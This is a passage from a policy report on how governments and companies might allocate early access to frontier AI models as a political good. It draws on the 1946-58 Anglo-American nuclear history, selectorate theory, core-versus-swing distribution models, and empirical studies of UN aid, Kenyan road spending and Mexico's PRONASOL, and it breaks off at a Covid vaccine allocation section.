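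Governments can also threaten to use other models. RUSI reports that in Britain, BAE Systems, Babcock, Thales UK and others have announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The European Commission has proposed laws to expand computing capacity. These projects will take years and may never reach the frontier, but Chinese open-weight models are available immediately. ORF Middle East writes that DeepSeek's V4 models cost about a seventh as much to use as Claude Opus 4.7, and that CAISI placed them about eight months behind the American frontier. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models, Chinese models' share of use rose from under 2 percent in October 2024 to more than 45 percent in April 2026.

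This option doesn't depend on anyone keeping a promise, because neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off a model that a government runs on its own chips. But the model is months behind the frontier and may contain hidden flaws, since its developer publishes the weights but not the training data. ORF Middle East also expects the United States to treat heavy users of Chinese models with the suspicion it showed towards buyers of Huawei's telecoms equipment. Threatening to switch to Chinese models works best on American companies that would lose ordinary business customers, and is less useful to a cyber-defence agency that needs the best model this month.

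A government might also offer concessions in an unrelated area, such as trade terms, much as some countries have traded votes at the United Nations for aid. That may secure access quickly, but it encourages the United States to ask for more whenever a better model appears.

### The McMahon Act and the 1958 agreement

Britain has lost access to a new American technology before. During the Second World War its scientists helped the United States build the atomic bomb, and in 1944 Churchill and Roosevelt agreed that full cooperation should continue after the war. In August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act, which prohibited sharing secret information about nuclear weapons with any foreign country, including Britain. Most members of Congress did not know about the wartime agreements, which the two leaders had kept secret.

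A small group of British ministers decided in January 1947 to build an atomic bomb without American help. In January 1948, still seeking American help, Britain gave up its wartime right to veto American use of the bomb and let the United States take two years of the Belgian Congo's uranium output, which both countries had a claim to. In return it got information on a limited list of topics that did not include weapon design. Talks about closer cooperation broke down in 1950, after the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had worked on the bomb in both countries, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union.

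Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in November 1957. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, a month before the hydrogen bomb test, and President Eisenhower wanted the allies to pool their research. In the summer of 1958 Congress changed the law to let the United States share weapon designs with an ally that had made "substantial progress" on its own weapons. Only Britain qualified, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958. Britain soon based one of its hydrogen bombs on an American design.

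Britain's past help had not protected its access to American nuclear work, and its uranium concessions had gained it little. It regained full cooperation after it had built its own weapons. This suggests that a government seeking access to frontier AI today would do better to develop a national model than to offer testing expertise or data centres. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because Sputnik changed American opinion at the same time. Without Sputnik, Congress might still have withheld full cooperation after Britain built a hydrogen bomb.

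The comparison also fails because a British bomb that worked in 1952 still worked in 1958, whereas an AI model that matches the frontier when its developer finishes it will be behind within months. Britain would have to keep spending to stay level, largely on chips designed by American companies. Britain could also have kept the knowledge it received in 1958 if relations had worsened, but a customer that loses access to a hosted model keeps only the work it has already done.

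Other differences favour today's allies. Anthropic and OpenAI want foreign customers and have objected to losing them, whereas the US government owned the bomb's secrets and no company was trying to sell them. Allies can also download AI models published by a rival power, while no rival was publishing bomb designs. The allies waited 18 days for the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to end, compared with Britain's twelve-year wait for access to the bomb's secrets.

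The restrictions ended after 18 days because Lutnick could lift them by letter, just as he had imposed them. Changing the McMahon Act required an act of Congress, which prolonged Britain's exclusion but also gave the later agreement a firm legal basis. That agreement is still in force, while no ally has a comparable guarantee of access to a frontier model.

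## How rulers distribute goods: two theories

An allocator that can grant and withdraw early access could use that power to win political support. Political scientists have long studied how leaders do this with government jobs, contracts, subsidies and aid. Selectorate theory explains when a leader will reward a small group of supporters instead of providing things that benefit everyone. A separate set of models, about elections, addresses whether a party should reward groups that already support it or groups it might win over.

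### Selectorate theory

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues asked why leaders who bring peace and prosperity often lose office while leaders who preside over corruption, war and misery keep it. They argued that it depends mainly on how many supporters a leader needs to stay in power.

The selectorate is everyone who has a formal say in choosing the leader, or who could join the group that keeps the leader in power. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. S and W are the sizes of these two groups. In a simple two-candidate election, the selectorate is the electorate and the winning coalition is just over half of those who vote. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be all the party's members and the winning coalition a few dozen senior officials.

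The leader also controls a budget, R. The leader can spend it on public goods, which benefit everyone in the country, and on private goods, which go only to members of the coalition, and keeps whatever is left. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002), which presents the formal model, counts national security and the rule of law as public goods. Its examples of private goods include bribes, state-granted monopolies and, in countries with shortages, access to special shops that take only foreign currency.

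Suppose a leader has a budget of 1,200 and could spend all of it on a public good worth 5 to every resident. If the leader instead divides the money among a coalition of 10, each member gets 120, which is much better for them than the public good. In a coalition of 100, each member gets 12, which is still better than 5. At 240 members, each share is 5, the same as the value of the public good. In any larger coalition, members gain more from the public good than from a share of the money.

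In a country of 10,000 people, this public good would be worth 50,000 in total, more than 40 times its cost. A leader with a coalition of 10 would still choose the private payments, because the other 9,990 residents have no way to remove the leader. Even a leader who cared only about staying in power would provide the public good if he or she needed 5,000 supporters.

Most policies mix the two kinds of good. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues cite the political scientist Robert Bates on farm policy in Africa, where many governments forced farmers to sell their crops to a state board at a low fixed price. The governments then offered cheap loans, seed and fertiliser to keep production up. A higher crop price would have helped every farmer, but officials could choose who got the fertiliser. The general restriction made relief from it valuable, and governments could reserve that relief for their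 supporters.

### Why members of a small coalition stay loyal

A leader can often hold a coalition together without paying out the whole budget, because members who desert take a risk. A challenger may offer them more than they get now, but once in power, the challenger will choose a permanent coalition and may leave some of them out. If the challenger needs W supporters and can pick them from a selectorate of S people, a deserter's chance of being included is W/S.

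The table shows how this affects the leader's costs in a simplified version of the model. The budget is 1,200 a year, the coalition has 10 members, and the leader provides only private goods. Members value each year's benefit half as much as the previous year's.

| Size of selectorate | Deserter's chance of a place | Yearly payment that keeps a member loyal | What the leader keeps each year |
|---|---|---|---|
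| 10 | 100% | 120 | 0 |
| 20 | 50% | 80 | 400 |
| 100 | 10% | About 63 | About 570 |

When the selectorate has 20 people, a member who stays with the leader gets 80 a year, which is worth 160 in total (80 now, 40 for next year, 20 for the year after, and so on). The challenger can offer at most 120 in the first year, by dividing the whole budget among 10 people. After that, a deserter has a one-in-two chance of getting 80 a year, which adds 40 to the value of deserting. Both choices are worth 160, so the leader doesn't need to pay more than 80.

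The leader therefore benefits when many people could replace each coalition member. A one-party state can create such a pool by admitting millions of people to the party while only a few dozen of them decide who rules. Coalition members would prefer a smaller pool, since the leader has to treat them better when they are harder to replace.

In the model, each member of the selectorate has some personal or ideological attachment to the leader, called an affinity. Leaders prefer to include people with a high affinity because a challenger would have to offer them more. Everyone knows how attached people are to the current leader, but nobody knows which people the challenger will favour until the challenger takes office, so deserters can't be sure of a place in the challenger's coalition.

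### Criticisms of selectorate theory

Critics have questioned whether the size of the winning coalition explains anything that democracy does not. The theory's creators estimated coalition size from data that other researchers use to measure democracy, and the two measures are closely correlated. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, redid the book's main statistical tests with a proper control for democracy, and 33 of the 70 results lost their significance or reversed. The theory's creators replied in the same journal issue with new tests meant to separate coalition size from other features of democracy. The criticism is serious because elections usually come with courts, newspapers and opposition parties, any of which could also push leaders towards public goods. It affects the theory's arithmetic less, since private payments still become more expensive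 as a leader needs more supporters.

Some governments with small coalitions have also provided public goods on a large scale. *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance* (Hanson and Gallagher, 2012) compares the theory with the record of East Asia's "developmental states". South Korea and Taiwan, for example, built good schools and grew quickly under authoritarian rule, even though in the basic model a leader with few essential supporters has little reason to educate everyone else.

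One reply is that people outside the coalition can revolt. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith added this threat to the theory in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*. A leader who fears a revolution can provide more public goods to calm people down, or can suppress the public goods that help them organise, such as freedom of assembly and information. The choice depends partly on the government's source of income. A government funded by oil or foreign aid can suppress its citizens and keep its income, but one that taxes their work needs them to be productive. The revised theory fits South Korea and Taiwan better, as neither had much oil. It is also more complicated, because coalition size alone no longer predicts what a leader will do.

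The model also assumes that all coalition members are equally important and receive the same rewards. In reality, a general who commands the capital's garrison can demand more than a provincial official. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reply that these assumptions keep the mathematics manageable and that they have relaxed them in other models. Their treatment of ideology is a bigger limitation. They assume that supporters feel very little affinity for a leader, because a leader could keep strongly attached supporters without giving them anything. The model therefore explains little about leaders with a devoted following.

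How long a leader has ruled may also matter. In *Political Life Cycles*, Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2023) argue that the longer leaders stay in power, the fewer benefits they provide overall, and the larger the share of those benefits that are private goods. They find that coalition size has a larger effect than time in power.

### Core supporters or swing groups

In selectorate theory, a leader chooses between private and public goods, but a party that wants to win an election must also decide which groups to favour. Its core supporters already lean towards it. Swing groups have little preference between the parties, so either party could win them over.

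In 1986 Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins argued that parties should spend mainly on their core supporters. Stokes (2005) reviews this debate in *Perverse Accountability* and explains their reasoning: a candidate is in frequent contact with core supporters and can predict fairly well how they will respond to a benefit, so spending on them is less risky than spending on strangers.

Lindbeck and Weibull (1987) reached the opposite conclusion in *Balanced-budget redistribution as the outcome of political competition*. In their model, two parties promise to tax some groups and give the money to others. Voters care about their own income and about other differences between the parties, such as ideology and the candidates' personalities. The parties know how much each voter values income but can only estimate the voter's other preferences. Each party tries to win by as many votes as possible.

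If the members of each group are alike, both parties adjust their promises until the following product is the same for every group:

*value of an extra dollar to a member × share of the group at the point of indifference*

The second term is a probability density that measures how many voters a small payment would move from one party to the other. Suppose a swing group and a core group are the same size and have an average income of $30,000 between them. The density is 0.4 in the swing group and 0.2 in the core group, and an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. Both parties will then promise taxes and payments that leave members of the swing group with $40,000 and members of the core group with $20,000, because a party promising anything else could gain votes by moving towards that split.

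Lindbeck and Weibull also found conditions that change this result. Groups get less when benefits cost more to deliver to them. If people who are nearly indifferent between the parties tend to stay at home, parties favour those who are undecided about whether to vote. A party that needs active campaigners may have to offer a programme that excites them, so the two parties can make different promises. And if parties try to maximise their chance of winning, rather than their margin, they tend to favour supporters of the more popular party.

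In *The Determinants of Success of Special Interests in Redistributive Politics*, Dixit and Londregan (1994; final version 1996) showed that both answers can be right. Two parties compete for swing groups if they are equally good at delivering benefits to every group, but each may favour its own supporters if it is better at delivering benefits to them. A party with close ties to a neighbourhood knows what people there need and wastes less of what it spends.

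The next table gives a simplified example with invented numbers. Each option's rough score is the share of a group whose votes the party can change, multiplied by the share of the party's spending that reaches the group.

| Group | Share whose votes can change | Share of the benefit that arrives | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core group | 10% | 95% | 0.095 |
| Swing group, fairly easy to reach | 30% | 60% | 0.18 |
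| Swing group, hard to reach | 30% | 30% | 0.09 |

The swing group is the better choice if 60 percent of the benefit reaches it, but not if only 30 percent does. The two groups' scores are equal at just under 32 percent. Dixit and Londregan add that, under some conditions, a party may even tax its core supporters and spend the money on winning over others.

These models treat every benefit as an attempt to change how someone votes. Cox (2010), in *Swing voters, core voters, and distributive politics*, points out that parties also want to turn out their own supporters and influence which candidates or parties compete. Both aims strengthen the case for rewarding core supporters. In the example above, suppose another 20 percent of the core group would vote for the party, but only if it rewarded them for turning out. A voter who switches from the rival adds two votes to the party's margin, because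 the rival also loses one, while an extra supporter who turns out adds one. For every 100 people in each group, spending on the core group now adds 38 votes to the margin, and spending on the easier swing group adds 36.

Parties can combine these methods. *Varieties of Clientelism* (Gans-Morse, Mazzuca and Nichter, 2014) describes four: paying voters to switch, paying supporters to turn out, paying opponents to stay at home, and paying nonvoters who don't favour the party to turn out and vote for it. The best mix depends on conditions such as whether voting is compulsory and how secret the ballot is. A benefit given to a known supporter could therefore have several motives, and it doesn't prove that the party was wasting money on a vote it already had.

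Threats of violence can also change the result. Swing voters can demand a lot from politicians who compete for them. Robinson and Torvik show that where violence is possible, a ruling party may therefore prefer to stop swing voters from voting, and that this can be more attractive than excluding the opposition's core supporters.

### Why revocable benefits bind those who receive them

Stokes criticises both the core and the swing models for ignoring the possibility that parties and voters will break their bargains. A party can promise jobs and forget about them after the election, and a voter can accept a gift and then vote for someone else in a secret ballot. If they deal with each other only once, neither has a reason to keep the bargain, so the party gives nothing and the voter's choice stays the same.

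The bargain can work if both sides expect to deal with each other again and the party can find out, at least roughly, how people voted. Stokes describes many ways parties could find out. Before American states introduced the modern secret ballot in the late nineteenth century, parties printed their own ballots on paper of different colours or weights. Some early voting machines in New Jersey made clicks that revealed the voter's choice. In Argentina, party workers handed voters a ballot in the taxi to the polling station so nobody had time to swap it. In a 2003 survey of 2,000 people in four Argentine provinces, 37 percent thought party workers could find out how someone in their neighbourhood had voted.

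The monitoring does not have to be very accurate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a party gives a voter a bag of food worth 10 before every election. The voter mildly prefers the other party, so voting for this one reduces their satisfaction by 6 and leaves a net gain of 4 each time. If the voter values each election's benefits 10 percent less than the previous one's, all the future gains together are worth 36. A voter who takes the food and votes for the other party gains 6 but risks losing the 36, so keeping the bargain is better if the chance of getting caught is more than one in six.

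The same example shows which voters it makes sense to reward. A loyal supporter would lose nothing by voting for the party, so a threat to vote for its rival isn't credible. A strong opponent who would lose 12 by voting for the party won't do so for a bag worth 10. Stokes concludes that parties should give these rewards to people between the two, which puts her closer to Lindbeck and Weibull. An Argentine party worker who had 10 bags for about 40 voters told the researchers that she gave the bags to the people who complained the most.

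Parties often reward loyal voters anyway. In a later book, Stokes and her co-authors explain this through brokers, the local agents who hand out benefits for a party. Party leaders want to win over new voters, but a broker may want a reliable local following, and loyal voters are the easiest people to recruit.

Beatriz Magaloni's *Voting for Autocracy* lists kitchen appliances, land titles and public-sector jobs among the rewards used by the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), which governed Mexico for about seven decades. These rewards differed in how much control they gave the party later. It couldn't easily take back an appliance, but it could dismiss a public employee, who therefore had a reason to keep supporting the party at the next election.

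The PRI could also pressure whole towns. Local governments relied on money from the central government, and the party threatened to cut funding to any town that elected the opposition, according to a summary on adambrown.info of research by Alberto Diaz-Cayeros, Magaloni and Barry Weingast. Even a town where most people preferred another party had reason to vote for the PRI. An essay from the Hoover Institution calls this system both tragic and brilliant, because citizens put up with corruption and poor services but still helped keep the PRI in power with their votes.

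This is patronage, which means giving benefits in return for political support, with the implied threat of withdrawing them. The threat can work without anyone carrying it out. If every town votes for the PRI to protect its funds, an observer will see no cuts and might conclude that the party treats all towns fairly.

### Why newcomers doubt a leader's promises

A revocable benefit gives the leader power over people who already have it. But it also makes the leader's promises less valuable to people who don't, since the leader could withdraw the benefit after gaining their support. A challenger has a similar problem with deserters from the leader's coalition, who can't be sure of a place in the new one.

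In a democracy, people can sometimes take a broken promise to court. Boix and Svolik (2009) note that a dictator's allies have no independent authority to turn to, because any body strong enough to enforce the dictator's promises would also limit the dictator's power. Magaloni argues in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (2008) that this hurts dictators too, because allies who can't count on being treated well for their loyalty have less to lose by joining a plot. A ruling party can help by giving its members a lasting share in power and careers that depend less on the dictator's favor.

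Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) distinguish sharing the benefits of power from sharing power itself. A ruler who pays an ally generously but can stop whenever he likes has shared only the benefits. To share power, he must give the ally something that makes the deal harder to break, such as control over certain decisions or the backing of an outside body that can enforce it. This is difficult to arrange in countries with weak institutions, because a ruler who can ignore the courts can also ignore the agreement. In those countries, such deals may hold only if the ally has its own means of force.

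### Early access as a political good

In these theories' terms, early access is a private good that an allocator can limit to chosen recipients. If the allocator controls a hosted model, it can also withdraw access at any time. The table compares early access with other benefits.

| Benefit | Can the giver limit it to chosen recipients? | Can the giver take it back? | Is it worth less if more people have it? |
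|---|---|---|---|
| One-off cash payment | Yes | Hardly ever | Only slightly |
| Government job | Yes | Often | Only slightly |
| Early access to a hosted model | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they compete with each other |
| A private copy of a model's weights | Yes, until someone leaks it | No | Yes, if they compete with each other |
| A published software repair | No | No | No |

Early access is most like a government job. The allocator can end it without having to recover anything, and a company that builds its products or security work around a model has more to lose with each month of access. The threat of losing access becomes much weaker if a rival developer sells an equally capable model or someone publishes the weights of one.

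An allocator can also monitor recipients more easily than a party can monitor voters, who cast secret ballots. A developer can use its records of requests to check whether a customer obeys the terms of use, but rarely whether it supports a politician. Politicians can judge that support from large companies' public statements, appearances at official events and political donations, which companies often have to disclose.

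In the selectorate model, each supporter's reward shrinks as the coalition grows because more people divide a fixed budget. Early access also loses value as more people get it, but because competitors share the head start. In the earlier example of the accounting firm, a four-month head start was worth $5.8 million to one firm, but only $1.16 million to each of five firms in the same market. If the allocator instead gave access to one firm in each of five similar but separate markets, each could gain the full $5.8 million. An allocator with enough computing capacity could therefore reward many supporters at little cost by choosing one from each industry, which a leader with a fixed sum of money cannot do.

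Recipients also differ in how much of the benefit reaches them, as in Dixit and Londregan's model. A small hospital without security engineers would struggle to use a new AI model, so an allocator seeking its support would do better to send engineers as well, or to offer something else.

The theories fit less well when the allocator is a company. A chief executive needs the support of the board and the main investors, who usually care about profit, and can satisfy them by selling early access to whoever pays the most. The customers receive a private good without belonging to the executive's winning coalition. Companies could still seek political power. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a scenario in which a highly concentrated AI industry harms firms it dislikes by denying them essential applications. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely extreme that depends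 on how hard it is for competitors to catch up.

An elected leader has a different reason to be careful with exclusive access. Someone who needs tens of millions of votes can't win them by giving a new model to 200 companies, and most voters gain more from a general release. On selectorate theory alone, a large democracy should therefore rely less on exclusive access than a dictatorship would. But politicians also need donors and campaigners, who are few enough to be given private rewards. A government could also use access to win concessions from companies or foreign states, which have no vote.

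Private access can also produce public goods, such as Mozilla's repairs to Firefox. Suppose access is worth 120 to a supporter who makes a browser, and the resulting repairs are worth 5 to every resident. The leader can then both reward the supporter and provide a public good by granting access. A short list of recipients is therefore weak evidence of patronage, and public benefit is weak evidence against it.

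Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues discuss a similar problem with defence spending, which protects the whole country but also enriches contractors. In their view, contractors gain less from open bidding than from a government that gives contracts to its friends regardless of price or quality. For early access, the comparable questions are who else could have produced the same repairs and whether they had a fair chance to get the model. Published criteria make that easier to check, although an allocator can still write them to suit a company it has already chosen.

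## What aid and public spending show about political distribution

A leader's supporters often need the goods they receive. If a ruling party's strongholds are also the country's poorest regions, for example, even a fair rule would send them the most aid. To separate politics from need, researchers look for events that change a recipient's political value but not its need, and check whether its share of aid changes.

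### Aid to members of the UN Security Council

The UN Security Council has five permanent members with a veto (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten temporary members that serve two-year terms. A resolution needs nine votes, so even if all the permanent members support it, at least four temporary members must vote for it too. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, asked whether developing countries get more aid while they hold a temporary seat. They used data on American economic and military aid from 1946 to 2001 and on UN development aid from 1960 to 2001.

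Kuziemko and Werker compared each country's aid in years when it held a UN Security Council seat with its aid in other years, allowing for worldwide changes in aid and for regional trends. They did this because influential countries such as Brazil serve more often than countries such as Laos and might get more aid anyway. They estimated that a seat increased a country's US aid by 59 percent and its UN aid by 8 percent on average. The US estimate passes only a lenient statistical test, and the UN estimate could be due to chance.

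The stronger evidence comes from the years when votes mattered most. The researchers sorted years into three groups by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned both the United Nations and the Security Council. In the years with the fewest articles, members got essentially no extra US aid. In the years with the most, which included the 1990–91 crisis over Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, their US aid rose by nearly 170 percent and their UN aid by 53 percent. Countries start campaigning for a seat years in advance, so they can't arrange to serve during a crisis.

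The timing within each term also fits vote buying. The table shows the study's estimates as percentage differences from a country's usual level of aid.

| Year | US aid | UN aid |
|---|---|---|
| Year before election to the Council | −4% | 0% |
| Year of election | +52% | +7% |
| First year of the term | +55% | +10% |
| Second year of the term | +104% | +19% |
| First year after the term | +22% | +13% |
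| Second year after the term | +16% | +4% |

Many of the individual figures are uncertain, but US aid was clearly higher during the election year and the term than in the three years before and after. UN aid probably fell more slowly because the UN data record money paid out, while the US data record money promised.

This pattern counts against two innocent explanations. If a seat had merely drawn donors' attention to a country's poverty, aid should have stayed high after the country left. If the country had been gaining influence for other reasons, aid should have started to rise before the election. Members cannot serve two terms in a row, so a country must leave when its term ends, regardless of its merits or needs.

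Research on the US Congress lacks this advantage. Kuziemko and Werker cite a 1974 study by John Ferejohn, who found that members of public works committees got more new projects for their constituencies than other members did. But politicians can seek seats on the committees that matter most to their voters. A representative whose district already has a naval base has good reason to join a defence committee, so military spending in the district may be why the representative sought the seat.

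The UN results also suggest that the United States was responsible for the extra aid. In busy years, Council members got 63 percent more aid from the children's agency UNICEF, whose executive directors had all been American since 1947. The increase from the UN Development Programme, where American influence was weaker, was smaller and could have been due to chance. Aid from three other agencies showed no clear pattern. If many countries had been trading favours through the UN, the extra aid should have come from more of its agencies.

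The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Some countries received no US aid in some years, and the researchers entered those zeros as $1 because their method uses logarithms and zero has no logarithm. A rise from $1 to $1 million then counts as an enormous proportional increase. When they left the zeros out, the estimated increase in busy years fell from 170 percent to about 40 percent, though it was still statistically significant. In that version, members also got about 41 percent less aid than usual in the quietest years, which vote buying doesn't obviously explain.

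The study also can't show that the aid changed any votes. Nobody can observe how a country would have voted without it, and governments avoid putting resolutions to a vote when they expect to lose. The 2003 resolution to authorise the invasion of Iraq, for example, never came to a vote.

### Roads and the president's ethnic group in Kenya

Within a country, a change of president can suddenly alter a region's political value. *The Value of Democracy* (Burgess, Jedwab and colleagues, 2015) uses such changes to study road building in Kenya's 41 districts from 1963 to 2011. Roads took about 15 percent of the government's development budget, and the president's office tightly controlled where they went. Because 38 of the districts had an ethnic majority, the researchers could see which groups benefited.

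Kenya had three presidents in this period: Jomo Kenyatta, a Kikuyu, until 1978; Daniel arap Moi, a Kalenjin, until 2002; and then Mwai Kibaki, another Kikuyu. Kenyatta's government banned the main opposition party in 1969, and Moi allowed multiparty elections again in 1992. Because the president stayed the same through each change, the researchers could separate the effect of the political system from that of the president's ethnicity.

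Each district's score is its share of road spending divided by its share of the 1962 population. A district with 2 percent of the people and 4 percent of the spending would score 2. Over the whole period, districts that shared the president's ethnicity got about twice as much spending as their population alone would predict, and under autocracy they got almost three times as much.

The clearest change came in 1978, when Kenyatta died unexpectedly of natural causes and Moi, his vice president, succeeded him. Under Moi, road spending in Kalenjin districts rose from about half their proportional share to close to three times that proportional share, while spending in Kikuyu districts fell sharply. Greater need for roads in the Kalenjin districts could hardly explain an increase of that size.

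Burgess and colleagues also tested whether these districts were simply good places to build. They simulated a network that connected the most promising pairs of towns first, using this score:

*market potential = combined population of the two towns ÷ distance between them*

Suppose one pair of towns has a combined population of 30,000 and is 50 kilometres apart, while another has 120,000 people and is 300 kilometres apart. The first pair scores 600 and the second 400, so the first gets its road sooner. In each period, the simulation added the same length of paved road as the government had built. The simulated network showed no significant bias towards the president's group, but in the real network the group's districts got almost five times the length of paved road that their population would predict.

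The simulation helps test the claim of favouritism, but it measures need only by commercial promise. A remote district might need a road to reach a hospital even if few traders would use it. The simulated results also vary too much to rule out some advantage for the president's districts under the neutral rule.

The data show that favouritism fell under democracy. The researchers conclude that it disappeared, but how far it fell is less certain. In their preferred calculation, the president's districts still had an advantage under democracy of 0.4 times the national average in spending per person and nearly 1.9 times the national average in new paved road. Neither figure is statistically different from zero, but the second is too large to dismiss. In their other calculations for paved roads, the remaining advantage was close to zero or negative.

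Holding a cabinet seat helped an ethnic group much less than holding the presidency. Kenyan cabinets included ministers from many ethnic groups, even under autocracy, but districts that shared the ethnicity of the public works or finance minister got no measurable advantage. Districts that shared the vice president's ethnicity did benefit, receiving about two and a half times the average spending under autocracy. An investigator should therefore find out who makes the decisions before treating membership in a governing body as a sign of influence.

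### PRONASOL and the return on loyal voters

Mexico's experience shows why a party might keep paying people who already support it. PRONASOL, the National Solidarity Programme, ran from 1989 to 1994 under President Carlos Salinas to reduce poverty. It cost an average of 1.18 percent of national income a year and paid for projects proposed by community organisations and local governments. In *The Political Logic of Poverty Relief*, Diaz-Cayeros, Estévez and Magaloni argue that the ruling PRI diverted the money to meet its electoral needs. An official told them that when the next government tried to audit the programme, it found that many projects listed as built had been abandoned or did not exist.

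*Voting for Autocracy* uses the allocations to more than 2,400 municipalities over the programme's whole life. With these records, researchers can compare equally poor places that differ in their support for the ruling party. The comparison is weaker than the one in Kenya unless the politics of a place also changes, because a party stronghold may differ from other towns in ways that poverty figures miss.

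Diaz-Cayeros and colleagues expect parties to give jobs and other benefits they can withhold from individuals mainly to core supporters. They offer three reasons:

- Repeated benefits hold a coalition together when voters have little ideological attachment to the party.
- Party workers know their regular supporters and can more easily tell when one of them takes a benefit and votes for a rival.
- The party also knows the smallest payment each supporter will accept, so it can keep more for itself.

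In this account, people are loyal partly because the party has given them benefits, which makes the core and swing theories harder to test. Suppose a party has favoured a wavering town for ten years and the town now votes for it by a wide margin. Someone who looks only at recent elections will conclude that the party rewards its core supporters, although it began by winning over a swing group. Investigators should therefore classify recipients by their politics before the benefits started.

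After PRONASOL, the government gave officials less freedom to choose who received money. In 1997 it started Progresa, which paid poor mothers who sent their children to school and took them to health clinics. Officials selected families by poverty measures, and a family could lose the payments only by failing to meet these conditions. Another reform divided money for local public works among municipalities by a formula based on poverty.

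In 2009 the researchers interviewed recipients of payments from Progresa's successor in 48 poor villages in the state of Oaxaca. All of them said their benefits were secure. One recalled, "Before, you had to be with the PRI to get anything from the government." The interviews are good evidence that recipients no longer feared punishment, but they don't show that the formula alone removed that fear. The PRI had also lost control of the lower house of Congress and then the presidency, so it had less power to punish anyone.

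A formula can also leave some decisions to politicians. Mexico's public works formula set how much each municipality received, but the mayor still decided which neighbourhoods got the money. Diaz-Cayeros and colleagues also found that benefits handed out at politicians' discretion won significantly more votes than benefits people received by right. Benefits received by right did more to reduce poverty, but a party in power has an electoral reason to prefer discretionary ones.

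### How far the evidence favours core or swing groups

Under autocracy, Kenyan presidents clearly favoured their core supporters, if the president's ethnic group counts as his core. In the model Burgess and colleagues use, the president does this even if he doesn't care about the group's welfare, because he needs its support to stay in office. Members of the group put up with high taxes because they expect a president from another group to treat them worse.

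Competitive elections in Kenya did not lead presidents to favour swing groups. The Kamba, Luhya and Luo made up about 37 percent of the population and could decide an election, but their districts gained no more from democracy than those of other groups that did not share the president's ethnicity. Districts with closer contests in 1992 did not gain more either. These estimates are imprecise, so they do not rule out a modest effort to win swing districts.

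There is more evidence for the swing account among parties that were in danger of losing. *Electoral Risk and Redistributive Politics in Mexico and the United States* compares PRONASOL with the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's spending programmes of the 1930s. In both countries, the government responded to electoral risk by spreading money to less dependable voters. Magaloni, Diaz-Cayeros and Estévez (2007), in *Clientelism and portfolio diversification*, compare this to an investor's choice among assets. In their theory, the mix of private benefits and public goods depends on how poor the voters are, how strong the competition is and how likely the party is to lose.

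The Security Council study shows that aid increased when votes became more valuable, which both accounts could explain. Its main results don't separate America's friends on the Council from its wavering members, so they can't settle the question.

The evidence from Kenya and Mexico therefore favours the view that leaders reward their core supporters, at least when those leaders face little competition. A party that fears defeat has more reason to spend on voters whose support is uncertain, though it may keep spending on loyal ones too. So an allocator's past record may poorly predict whom it will favour once its position is under threat.

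### Tests for any allocated good

An investigator can adapt the methods of these studies to other goods that an allocator gives to some recipients and not others. No single test is conclusive, because the investigator must still rule out an innocent explanation for its result.

| Test | Example | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Does a recipient's share change when its political value changes and its need does not? | US aid rose when a country joined the Security Council and fell when it left | Something else changed at the same time |
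| Is the change larger when the recipient's support matters more? | US aid to Council members rose most in the busiest years | A crisis can also increase need |
| Would a neutral rule have chosen the same recipients? | The simulated road network did not favour the Kenyan president's districts | The rule may measure the wrong kind of need |
| Does the benefit depend on who controls the good? | The clearest rise in UN aid came through UNICEF | Recipients may have other links with whoever is in control |
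| Does a recipient's share fall after disloyalty? | The United States cut Yemen's aid after Yemen opposed it in the Council | The recipient's need or conduct may also have changed |

The first test works best with a comparison group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government gives 20 similar towns $100,000 a year each. Ten of the mayors join the president's party, and the next year their towns get $160,000 each while the other ten get $130,000. The whole country had a drought that year, which explains the increase in the second group. The $30,000 difference between the groups is the best estimate of what joining the party was worth to each town. If the ten mayors later leave the party and their towns' funding falls back to the level of the others, the political explanation becomes much stronger. But if the drought was worse in those ten towns, the extra money may have been a response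 to need.

To test whether a recipient was punished for disloyalty, an investigator needs to know what it did, when its share fell, and how similar recipients that stayed loyal fared. Kuziemko and Werker note that the United States cut Yemen's aid after Yemen refused to vote for the resolution authorising force against Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War. The order of events suggests punishment, but a stronger test would check whether countries with similar needs that had supported the resolution kept their aid.

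The type of good also affects where an investigator should look for evidence of punishment. Diaz-Cayeros and colleagues point out that a public works project, unlike a government job, is a fixed investment that everyone in the district can use. A government that wants to punish a disloyal town will therefore probably refuse it a new road rather than take away the existing one. A list of only cancelled benefits would miss this, so the investigator also needs the list of rejected requests.

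Finding no punishments proves little, since the threat alone may keep recipients loyal, as it did in Mexican towns under the PRI. Statistical tests also need many decisions to compare. Kuziemko and Werker had more than 5,000 yearly observations of US aid to individual countries, and Burgess and colleagues had about 2,000 such observations of spending in individual districts. Allocators of early access to AI models have made only a handful of choices, so investigators have to rely more on written criteria, stated reasons for each decision and cases in which similar applicants got different answers.

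## Covid-19 vaccines: published criteria and actual allocation

Covid-19 vaccines offer a fuller test of written allocation criteria than AI models do. Before any vaccine was ready, experts published rules for who should get doses first, and researchers later recorded where the doses went. Early access was valuable too, because it could help a country prevent deaths in its next wave of infections and reopen its economy sooner.

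### The WHO framework

In September 2020, about three months before the first vaccination outside a clinical trial, the World Health Organization (WHO) issued a framework for allocating scarce doses, based on six principles (WHO, 2020).

| Principle | What it asks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human well-being | Fewer deaths, less disruption and working essential services | Priority for older adults and health workers |
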